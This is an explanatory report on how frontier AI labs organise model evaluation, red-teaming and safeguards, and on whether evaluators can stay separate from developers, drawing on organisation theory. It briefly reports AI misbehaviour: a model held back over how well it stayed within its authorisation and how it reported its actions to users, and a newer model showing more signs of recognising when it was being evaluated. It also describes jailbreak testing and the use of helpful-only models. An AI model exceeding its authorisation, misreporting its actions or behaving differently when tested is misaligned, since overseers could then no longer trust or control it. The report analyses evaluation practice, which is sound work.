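# How frontier AI labs organise evaluation, and whether it can stay separate from model development

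## What the teams in a frontier AI lab do, and how often models ship

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear most often in this report. Each has capability teams, which make models stronger, and evaluation teams, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The lab uses those measurements to decide whether to train the model further, use it internally or sell it. Capability teams usually want their model to pass, and evaluation teams depend on them for access and for knowledge of what has changed since the last test. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how separate the two kinds of team should be.

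### From the first training run to public use

In pre-training, the first stage, a capability team trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. These runs are so large that a lab makes few of them. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter essay that draws on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, describes a few big runs a year and says researchers have to fit whatever improvements they have ready into those runs.

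The pre-training team hands the post-training team a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. Anyone with the file can run that version, test it or continue training it. The model the public sees is the last in a long series of checkpoints, and a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint that was tested.

The post-training team teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse some requests. Improvements can arrive more or less continuously. Interconnects reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the research institute Ai2, evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints between mid-July and 21 November 2024, or nearly eight a day. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds were experimental training runs, which became more frequent in the last few weeks. Tülu 3 had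 around ten target evaluations, while a frontier lab has hundreds, so the volume of evaluation at OpenAI or Google is presumably much higher.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, in some domain. As the Tülu figures suggest, capability teams run evaluations all the time, because they need scores to tell whether a change has helped. Evaluation teams use many of the same techniques, but to help decide whether the model is safe enough to use or release.

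A benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. So the post-training team passes a later checkpoint to the evaluation team, which looks for capabilities that could endanger public safety: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research.

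The Forum describes a sequence of tests that require increasing resources. Evaluators can first compare the new model with an older one the company has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, they may be able to stop there. Otherwise, they test it for the skills that experts consider the bottleneck for an attacker, such as practical laboratory work. If the model removes the bottlenecks, they simulate a large part of the attack. For example, they might have novices carry out a series of laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. In practice, labs often run these tests in parallel or go back and forth between them. Studies with human subjects and expert attackers take longer than automated benchmarks but come closer to the real danger.

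The evaluation team passes its findings to whoever decides on safeguards and release. What the findings commit those people to is set out in the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties capability levels to required tests, safeguards and decisions. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models, released in November 2026, met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra, the stronger of the two, was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

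The Frontier Model Forum says labs should consider "appropriate separation of duties between assessment and development teams" to make assessment more objective. This shows what the industry regards as good practice. But the Forum says its report does not describe any single company's methods, so the report is not evidence that a given lab separates these duties.

Red-teaming overlaps in time with capability testing, but red-teamers try to make the model fail or cause harm, so that the lab finds the weak points before others do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming from expert probing, in which specialists try out their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. For the biological scenarios, the specialists used a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. Red-teamers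 instead attack particular safeguards, and their attacks supply material for new evaluations.

Some of these testers work for other organisations. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5, and those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* notes that Google's published cybersecurity scores for Gemini 4 Carbon also come from tests without the model's usual safeguards. A lab needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what an attacker could get from it if they failed, and with safeguards to learn what an ordinary customer could get. Doing both roughly doubles this part of the work.

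Testers pass successful attacks to the people who build the safeguards, which limit harm from a model in use: refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on access. Post-training staff have to help with some of these, since the model has to learn to refuse. At this point the steps no longer follow a fixed order. During work on GPT-6.2, OpenAI saw both models become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and adjusted the boundaries of what the models would refuse; thezvi considered the problem only partly mitigated. The adjustment changed how the models behaved after testers had found a fault, so somebody had to test again or argue that the earlier results still held.

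The same model can ship with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. One set of capability results can serve for both products, but the safeguards need to be evaluated separately for each. They also need to be evaluated again when they change. According to Anthropic figures reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, so its safeguards changed along with the model.

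A lab's own staff usually use a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic reports that during pre-release testing, its new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment before the capability results. Engineers are therefore already relying on the model, and have a stake in keeping it, while evaluators may still be testing it.

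A release gate is the point at which a named person or body may approve, delay or stop a release. Who makes that decision differs from lab to lab. A lab can also release a model in stages. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity specialists, with wider access to follow as the company assessed its protections against misuse. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the wider rollout began on 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it reported its actions to users.

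The lab publishes a system card with the model, a report on how it trained and tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. System cards are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal deployment, jailbreaks, false statements, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and doesn't reach the Preparedness Framework until about page 71. It includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The card is dated 3 September, the day of the model's release, and the GPT-6.2 card also came out on release day. The evaluators' results therefore have to be ready and written up by the release date, which the product schedule also depends on.

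After release, the people who run the safeguards take over, watching for misuse and for behaviour that the tests missed. The capability teams are by then some way into the next model. Some of what the safeguards staff learn reaches the evaluators. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on how the model performs in cases that users had flagged, and another on a simulated deployment that used traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to forecast misaligned behaviour.

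### Release dates in 2026

The time between releases depends on which models are counted. The table includes only flagships, meaning the top model a lab offers to the general public or to any paying developer. Dates up to June come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Later dates come mostly from the companies: OpenAI's list of releases and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, and Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The date for Fable 5.1 is the publication date of 9to5Mac's report, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026).

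| Lab | Flagship | Release in 2026 | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 days |
| **OpenAI, mean** | | | **57 days** |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | |
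| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 days |
| **Anthropic, mean** | | | **55 days** |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | mid-October | about 8 months |
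| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | about 4 weeks |
| **Google, mean** | | | **132 days** |

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship about every eight weeks. OpenAI's mean was a little over 52 days up to GPT-6 Astra, and the 75-day wait for GPT-6.2 Astra raised it. During that wait, OpenAI held back a model and paused training its most capable systems, so its evaluators were not idle for those 75 days. A table of releases leaves out the work done on models that are never released.

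Google's figure is the least reliable, because it rests on two intervals and on a judgement about which models count as flagships. I would not count Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, because it belongs to a faster and cheaper line and scored 154.9 on Epoch's capabilities index, against 155.1 for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

a new flagship. If one does count it, along with Gemini 3.8 Flash from early September, Google's mean falls to 66 days. For November the choice is easier, since Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Carbon the company's most powerful model, ahead of the Neon and Hydrogen models of the same month.

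Counting every model would also shorten the intervals for the other two labs. Anthropic kept releasing Opus models below the Fable line. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Including the Astra launches before and after these, OpenAI had five launch dates, about 19 days apart on average. The smaller models still need some evaluation, but less of it, because comparing them with a stronger model that has already passed may be enough.

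The labs also tend to release models within days of each other. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), a technology blog, counted Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a Meta model within 72 hours in early September, and in November all three labs in the table released flagship models within nine days. This clustering would affect outside testers who work with several labs more than anyone inside a single lab.

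Epoch AI has measured the competition behind these dates. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No model has come close since; OpenAI's o1 managed a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. (Dividing those 28 months by 17 also gives about seven weeks, so a few odd cases are not driving the figure.)

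Some of these changes of lead are very narrow. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. The Decoder adds that the jumps from one leader to the next have become smaller as well as more frequent. Small steps should help evaluators, who can compare each model with the last one and concentrate on what is new. But a team that only compared each model with its immediate predecessor could miss how far the series had moved. Anthropic's flagships rose from 155.6 in February to 156.3, then 158.3, then 161.0 in June, a gain of more than five points with no single step as large as three.

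A lab can have several models in progress at once, so releasing one every eight weeks does not mean that evaluators have eight weeks for each. The average number of models under test equals the release rate multiplied by the time one round of testing takes. If a full round took twelve weeks, a lab releasing a flagship every eight weeks would have an average of one and a half rounds under way, before counting smaller models, repairs and candidates that never ship. Evaluators also have to keep revising their tests while the capability teams change the model. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once every model does well on them, and OpenAI found, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising an evaluation than GPT-6 Astra had eleven weeks earlier. Evaluators need the capability teams' help to know what has changed in the model.

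## Organisations built from nearly independent units

Evaluators can still do part of their work without that help. Organisation theorists have long asked how far one group in a company can work apart from the others. Many of their answers start from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped found AI research. Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems of very different kinds, from living cells to companies, tend to consist of parts within parts. He thought the strength of the interactions in a system showed where one part ended and the next began.

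### Near-decomposability

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period is affected only by their overall state.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will be about equally warm after several hours, although the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track later changes.

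Simon also represents this as a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal. Every entry outside the blocks is zero or below a small limit, which he calls epsilon. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because fewer systems qualify when epsilon is smaller.

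Simon compared department boundaries to the walls between rooms, because two people in the same department usually interact more than two people in different departments. He identified social groups by who interacts with whom, and remarked that an organisation's formal hierarchy exists only on paper. An organisation chart therefore can't show whether a lab's evaluators form a separate unit in his sense.

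Someone writing biology tests can work for a week without knowing what the post-training team changed each day. They only need to know roughly how capable the next checkpoint will be and when it will arrive. If a small change in how the model calls its tools stops the test software from running, the two teams are less independent than they seemed.

### The two watchmakers

Simon explains the advantage of such structures with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer a call, he loses only his work on the subassembly he was putting together.

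Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon multiplies three ratios to compare their working times:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final), while Tempus completes one. The ratio is 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and Hora about 5. The ratio is 20.
- Tempus finishes an assembly in about 44 of every million attempts, since 0.99 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.00004. Hora finishes in about nine attempts out of ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.

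The product, 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, is about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

A direct count of the expected steps gives about half that. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step and *q* = 1 − *p*. To get *n* parts in place, a watchmaker must first get *n* − 1 parts in place and then take one more step, which sends him back to the beginning with probability *p*. If *E*(*n*) is the expected number of steps, then *E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *pE*(*n*), so *E*(*n*) = (1/*qⁿ* − 1)/*p*. Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, needs about 2.32 million steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps per assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so Tempus needs about 1,970 times as many steps as Hora.

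The difference comes almost entirely from Simon's second ratio. He counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, but five is the cost of an interrupted attempt, and most of Hora's attempts run to the end and take ten steps. The average is about 9.6. Little hangs on the correction, and Simon himself warned against taking the figure seriously when he applied the parable to biological evolution. The frequency of interruptions matters far more:

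| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |

Without phone interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus takes about 50% longer than Hora on average. At 1%, and at one step a minute, Hora needs just under 20 hours for a watch, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work.

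A new checkpoint interrupts an evaluation team's work when it replaces the one under test. The team can keep its question sets, test software and trained graders, but it may have to produce its results again.

### How developers and evaluators depend on each other

Simon's matrix records how strongly units interact. James Thompson, a sociologist at Indiana University, asked what sort of dependence lay behind the interaction. In *Organizations in Action* (1967) he distinguished three patterns:

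- In pooled interdependence, units pass no work to each other, and each contributes separately to the organisation.
- In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input.
- In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other, so the work goes back and forth.

A lab has all three kinds of interdependence. Biology and cybersecurity evaluators can work side by side with little to exchange, which is close to pooled. Pre-training hands a checkpoint to post-training, which is mostly sequential. The link between developers and evaluators is sequential when the release decision is a plain yes or no, since a checkpoint goes to the evaluators and a report goes to whoever decides. The link becomes reciprocal when a finding leads the post-training team to change the model, because the model then comes back for more testing. OpenAI's late changes to the refusals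 of GPT-6.2 are an example.

Thompson thought that organisations trying to act rationally group people so that coordinating them takes as little effort as possible. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), which lists the claims in his book, they first put reciprocally dependent positions together in a local group with some autonomy, and then group sequentially dependent positions. They group people by similarity of work, and coordinate them through common rules, only when neither kind of dependence is present. They set up task forces or project groups to handle reciprocal links that still cross a boundary, and committees to handle leftover sequential links.

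On this reasoning, evaluators belong next to the post-training team. But Thompson allowed for a compromise in organisations with unique or custom tasks, where specialists belong to their own group for "housekeeping" and do the actual work in task forces. A lab that keeps its biologists in one evaluation department and lends them to each model's team would fit that description.

Another reason to draw a boundary, besides the effort of coordination, is that people who work closely together may not judge each other's work fairly. Nickols's list also includes the proposition that, where units coordinate by adjusting to each other as they go, organisations measure each unit by the confidence that the other units express in it. In a lab, the developers' opinion of the evaluators would then affect how managers rate the evaluators, which is a problem if the evaluators have just delayed a release.

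### An interaction matrix for four teams

The table below applies Simon's matrix to a lab. All the weights are invented and represent hours of joint work per week. Work inside a team is on the diagonal, and each pair of teams appears once.

| Invented hours per week | Pre-training | Post-training | Evaluation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 120 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Post-training | | 120 | 30 | 25 |
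| Evaluation | | | 80 | 15 |
| Safeguards | | | | 80 |

The total is 500 hours, of which 400 are inside the four teams and 100 are between them.

Suppose the lab puts pre-training and post-training in one unit, and evaluation and safeguards in another. Then 400 + 20 + 15 = 435 hours stay inside the units, or 87%. If the lab instead leaves pre-training on its own and combines the other three teams, 400 + 30 + 25 + 15 = 470 hours stay inside the units, or 94%.

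This comparison favours the second grouping because larger units always keep more of the contact inside, and a single unit containing everybody would score 100%. A fairer test takes only the 100 hours between teams and compares how many stay inside the units with how many would if all six pairs of teams had equal contact. Separating builders from checkers keeps two of the six pairs together, so the expected figure is 33 hours, and the actual figure is 35. Separating pre-training from the rest keeps three pairs together, so the expected figure is 50, and the actual figure is 70. With these weights, the natural gap in the work comes after pre-training, and there is hardly any gap between the people who build the model and the people who check it.

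A lab can change the weights by improving the interface between two subunits, meaning what they must agree on to work apart, such as formats, deadlines, access and criteria. Suppose the post-training team starts delivering every checkpoint in a fixed format with a full list of changes, and its contact with evaluation and with safeguards falls to 10 hours each. Only 65 hours of contact between teams remain, and both groupings now keep 35 of them within units. The split between builders and checkers does this with two pairs of teams instead of three, so it is now the better fit.

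Hours are a crude measure, though, because an hour spent on file formats counts the same as an hour in which a manager presses an evaluator to soften a finding. Contact might also fall because the developers have stopped telling the evaluators what they changed, and in this table that would look the same as a better interface. Telling the two apart requires a second table showing whose work depends on whose.

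### Conway's law and mirroring

Research on product design uses such a pair of tables. That research goes back partly to Melvin Conway, who wrote in 1968 that organisations that design systems are bound to produce "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". Computer scientists call this Conway's law. If a lab has separate groups for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, its tests will probably be divided the same way, and testing for a danger that combines two of these areas may be nobody's job.

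*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) states the idea in general form, using two matrices. The first records technical dependencies, where a change to one component may require a change to another. The second records ties between the people who do the work, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. The hypothesis is that the two matrices will have entries in the same places. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's depends on neither, Alice and Bob should have a tie to each other but not to Carol.

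Colfer and Baldwin think mirroring saves attention, which is scarce in any complex project. People who keep running into shared problems form ties, often without anyone planning it. The organisation's structure can also shape the product's design.

They reviewed 142 empirical studies. Among those that described firms and industries, 70% gave strong evidence of mirroring, 22% gave partial support and 8% gave none. Open collaborative projects, mostly in software, were different: 56% of the descriptive studies did not support the hypothesis. (These are counts of studies, so the 70% isn't the chance that a particular company's structure matches its product.)

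Mirroring is common but not always beneficial. Studies of performance revealed what Colfer and Baldwin call a mirroring "trap", in which a firm organised around its present product is unprepared for a new architecture developed elsewhere. For industries with fast-changing technology, they favour partial mirroring, where people know about more of the system than they work on. In a lab, that would mean evaluators who understand post-training well but don't do it.

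Customers can also give a firm reason to depart from mirroring. In *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, Leo proposed that firms using an industry-standard modular design stay more integrated than the design requires when their customers demand high performance or reliability, and the results supported this.

The open projects suggest a way to manage with fewer ties. Colfer and Baldwin attribute the projects' results to digital technologies that allow new forms of coordination. *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), an earlier version of the review, called this "actionable transparency", meaning roughly that contributors can see the design and act on what they see. A lab could give evaluators direct access to training logs and records of every checkpoint, so that they could see what had changed without waiting for a developer to tell them, and permission to read those records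 would then matter more than attending meetings.

### Whether a trained model can be divided

Simon's argument and the mirroring hypothesis are easiest to apply to a product that can be divided into separate parts. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) describes modularity as breaking a system into chunks that communicate through standardised interfaces. The parts of a module are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest of the system. Teams can then design and test modules in parallel, and replace one without rebuilding the others. The most modular products have a separate module for each function, according to *Modularity* (Pil and Cohen, 2006).

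A trained model doesn't fit this description well. Training adjusts one shared set of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. A lab can't normally give one team the parameters for biology and another the parameters for coding, and a change meant to affect one behaviour may alter others.

Ethiraj and Levinthal recount the development of Intel's Itanium chip, which shows what can happen when modules still depend on one another. The architects of the project, which had as many as 500 people, divided the chip's functions into modules, and separate groups worked on them without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit. When the project's leaders put the modules together in mid-1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, and found that a small change in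 one module upset the timing in others and could create work for several hundred people.

The Itanium engineers had a floor plan, but post-training staff have nothing comparable for a model's behaviour, so they find out what else a change has affected by testing the model again. This is a strong argument for keeping the people who fix a model close together, because if one team fixes a biology problem while another fixes a cybersecurity problem, each may undo some of the other's work.

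The system around the model is easier to divide, because classifiers, monitoring and access limits are separate pieces of software. Anthropic can therefore sell one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Refusals are harder to separate because they are part of the model.

Measurement is also easier to divide. Running a biology test doesn't alter the checkpoint, so a cybersecurity team can test the same file at the same time. A model's indivisibility is therefore a much weaker argument against separate testers than against separate repair teams. The argument still has some force, because a tester who doesn't know how to get the best performance out of a model may underestimate what it can do, and the people who know are often those who trained it.

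Zhou (2013), in *Designing for Complexity*, asked what companies do when their tasks are hard to separate. Zhou argued that the number of divisions should depend on how many interdependencies there are between tasks and whether those interdependencies can be broken into groups. Zhou tested this on American equipment manufacturers between 1993 and 2003. Firms had more divisions when their tasks were more complex, but fewer when their tasks were less decomposable. Hierarchy increased both with complexity and as tasks became less decomposable.

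A lab that followed this pattern would keep the work on a model in a few large units with more management above them. However, equipment manufacturers are very different from AI labs, and the study concerns coordination, not whether separate testers reach better judgements. In a summary of the research by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2013), Zhou says middle managers pull things together and make joint decisions. In a lab, they might decide whether a late change to the model requires a new round of tests. If the lab separates its evaluators and also removes layers of management to move faster, the leaders of the evaluation and development teams will have to settle that question between themselves, shortly before a release.

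### Units that a lab can copy

Labs keep adding products and risk areas, so they also need to know which units they can copy. A subunit is a part of an organisation with its own task and most of the resources it needs. A subunit is reproducible if the organisation can copy its design for a new product, model or risk area.

A lab organised by product gives every model line its own developers, evaluators and safeguards staff. Multidivisional firms work this way, with product divisions that run their own operations and a head office that divides the money between them. Thompson expected a similar structure in complex organisations whose major parts depended on each other reciprocally, with those parts grouped into self-sufficient clusters, each with its own domain. The back-and-forth between post-training and evaluation would then stay inside one division. But each division needs its own scarce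 specialists, and its evaluators work for the person whose product they are judging.

A lab can instead copy its evaluation unit for each risk area. For example, it can model a cybersecurity unit on the one that tests for biological dangers, with different experts and tests but the same kind of threshold and report format. These units exchange little work, so adding one hardly disturbs the rest. But they all need the same model checkpoint, and usually the same people in post-training.

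A lab that copies by function builds one evaluation department for all its models and adds similar teams as testing grows. Specialists can then move between models and apply common standards. Thompson expected organisations to have centralised functional divisions when scheduling was the only link between their core work and their dealings with the outside world. By the same logic, a single evaluation department suits a lab best when checkpoints arrive on schedule and few go back for repair.

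A lab has to know what makes one of these units work before it copies it. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) examines this problem in companies that grow by opening many similar outlets. It argues that a successful outlet depends on a set of interdependent routines, which the company discovers and adjusts by doing the work. To repeat that success, the company must learn which features matter, how to create them, and in what surroundings they work. A working outlet also serves as a template that staff can consult when a copy goes wrong.

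For an evaluation unit, the written part would include the decision its results inform, the threshold for each finding, the access and tools it needs, the time between receiving a checkpoint and reporting, and who receives the report. It would also have to specify which changes to the model require a new test. Common measures also matter in the multidivisional firm, because the head office can't compare a new division with the old ones unless they all report in the same terms.

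Pil and Cohen's work suggests how exact these documents should be, although it concerns rivals copying products. They explain that designers of modular products specify interfaces as ranges of values within which a part can change without disrupting the others. A lab might similarly promise its evaluators every release candidate at least ten working days before the decision, with and without safeguards, and leave everything else to the developers. Tightly connected designs are harder to copy because each designer can explain less about how the whole performs. An evaluation unit that relies on daily conversations with two or three people in post-training has the same weakness.

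Pil and Cohen also note that firms are encouraged to use modular designs for products they understand relatively well, because they have to keep the interfaces they choose for a long time. Biology testing, which progresses from benchmarks to studies of novices, is presumably easier to copy than testing for AI self-improvement.

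## What frequent change does to such organisations

A unit that a lab has copied successfully still has to cope with a new flagship model about every eight weeks. Simon's theory suggests that dividing the organisation into parts that barely affect one another should help, because each part can change without waiting for the rest, and problems in one need not spread. For example, a cybersecurity team could rewrite its tests after a new model broke them while the biology team carried on as before.

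The personal computer industry of the late 1990s is a good example. *Beating the Clock*, a study of how PC companies responded to rapid change, puts the life of a PC model at about three months in 1999. Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Computer, said the cost of materials had been falling by 50% a year, so parts quickly lost value in storage. PC makers could work at this speed partly because they bought standard parts from separate suppliers, so using a better disk drive didn't mean redesigning the processor.

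Ethiraj and Levinthal point out that the parts of the Windows operating system, unlike those of a PC, are not sold separately, which makes it hard to tell how good each one is. A trained model is more like Windows, so labs lack the standard parts that made fast releases manageable for PC makers, even though they release products at least as fast.

### Teams that undo each other's work

Ethiraj and Levinthal used a simulation to test the case for modularity, in the paper that recounts the Itanium project. They examined what happens when managers misjudge where the work naturally divides, and whether too many divisions or too few is worse.

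Their simulated firm has 30 yes-or-no decisions to make. These fall into five groups of six, with strong links inside each group and a few links between groups. Each decision contributes a value between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and on the others linked to it. The computer draws these values at random for every combination, and the firm's performance is their average:

performance = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₃₀) / 30

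Changing one decision can therefore raise its own value and lower several others.

The managers don't know about the five groups. They divide the decisions equally among a number of teams, from a single team with all 30 to 30 teams with one each. The same steps then repeat in every period:

1. Each team picks one of its decisions at random.
2. It works out how reversing that decision would affect the average value of its own decisions, if nothing else changed.
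3. It makes the change if its own average would rise, and otherwise leaves the decision alone.

All the teams do this at once, without considering the effect on the others. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the simulation 100 times, for 100 periods each, and averaged the results.

| Number of teams | Average performance after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5, matching the true groups | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575, without settling |

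A firm that decided everything at random would score about 0.5, so firms with 30 teams improved on random choice by only about 40% as much as firms with five teams did. Firms with three or six teams did about as well as those with five, while firms with 10 or 15 did significantly worse.

When there are many small teams, they undo each other's work. If two teams split a natural group of six decisions, each judges a change only by its effect on its own three. A change that looks good to one team may damage the other's results, and the other team's next change may do the same to the first. The performance of individual firms rose and fell in waves.

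A single team avoids this, but it tries only one change per period, while five teams try five. It also rejects any change that makes the firm worse even briefly, so it can get stuck with a mediocre design when a better one requires two or three changes at once. This did little damage in the experiment. According to a footnote in the paper, the single team had reached 0.6847 by the thousandth period, slightly above the level at which the five teams stopped improving. Too much integration mainly slowed the firm down, which matters for AI labs because they are short of time.

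Ethiraj and Levinthal then let firms copy whole modules from one another. When firms could improve only by copying, the result reversed, and those with too many modules did better than those with too few. Copying a large module replaces good choices along with bad ones, so small modules are easier to copy usefully. But when teams also kept improving their own decisions, the earlier result returned. Firms with five modules reached 0.718, while those with 15 or 30 hardly improved on their starting point. Copying works only if a module stays fairly stable, and constant changes inside very small modules prevented that. A lab that copies its cybersecurity evaluation unit for a new risk area could have the same problem if the original unit is changing its tests and report formats every few weeks.

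Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that managers who are unsure should err towards integration, but the difference per team is modest. In their regressions, each module too many lowers performance by 0.0075, and each module too few lowers it by 0.0059. The overall gap is much larger, mainly because a firm with five natural groups can have at most four teams too few but as many as 25 too many. The result is a reason to avoid extreme division, but it is little help in deciding whether a lab should have four teams or six. It also matters more for post-training groups that change the same model than for testers, who do not change the checkpoint.

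### When the links themselves change

In that simulation the links between decisions stay the same throughout, but a new technology can also change which parts affect one another. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) distinguishes changes to a product's components from changes to the links between them. A better motor for a ceiling fan changes a component. A portable fan uses much the same components, but they have to fit together differently, and a company that makes ceiling fans may not realise how much it has to relearn to make one.

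Henderson and Clark's evidence came from companies that made photolithographic aligners, the machines that position circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Over several generations of equipment, the leading companies repeatedly lost their position to newcomers, although they knew the components well and invested in the new equipment. Engineers at Kasper, one of the leading firms, examined a rival machine from Canon and took it for a copy of their own because they missed the changes in how its parts worked together.

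A company's habits come to follow the design of its product. Engineers learn whom to ask about a problem and which information they can ignore. This saves time while the design stays the same, but when the links between the product's parts change, people go on ignoring information that now matters. The study covers one industry, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that it happened to capable firms.

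If a lab's new model can run laboratory equipment by combining its skills in biology and software, the biology and cybersecurity teams might each find little change in their own area. An evaluation department organised around the dangers of earlier models would then be slow to notice the new danger.

*Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulates managers who try to remedy a poor structure by reorganising. Each run starts with 100 organisations that have divided the same decisions into departments at random. The managers can split a department, combine two departments, or move a decision from one to another. They compare only two departments at a time and have an imperfect view of which decisions belong together. If reorganising works perfectly, all 100 organisations end up with the one correct structure, so the number of different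 structures left at the end measures how far reorganising has failed.

The four versions of the simulation differ in whether influence between departments runs one way or both ways, and in how strong it is. One-way links correspond to what Thompson called sequential interdependence, and two-way links to what he called reciprocal interdependence.

| Links between departments | Structures left when nothing changes | Structures left with a 5% chance of change per period |
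|---|---|---|
| One-way, weak | 1 | about 25–35 |
| One-way, strong | 1 | about 25–35 |
| Two-way, weak | about 6 | about 30 |
| Two-way, strong | the original variety remains | the original variety remains |

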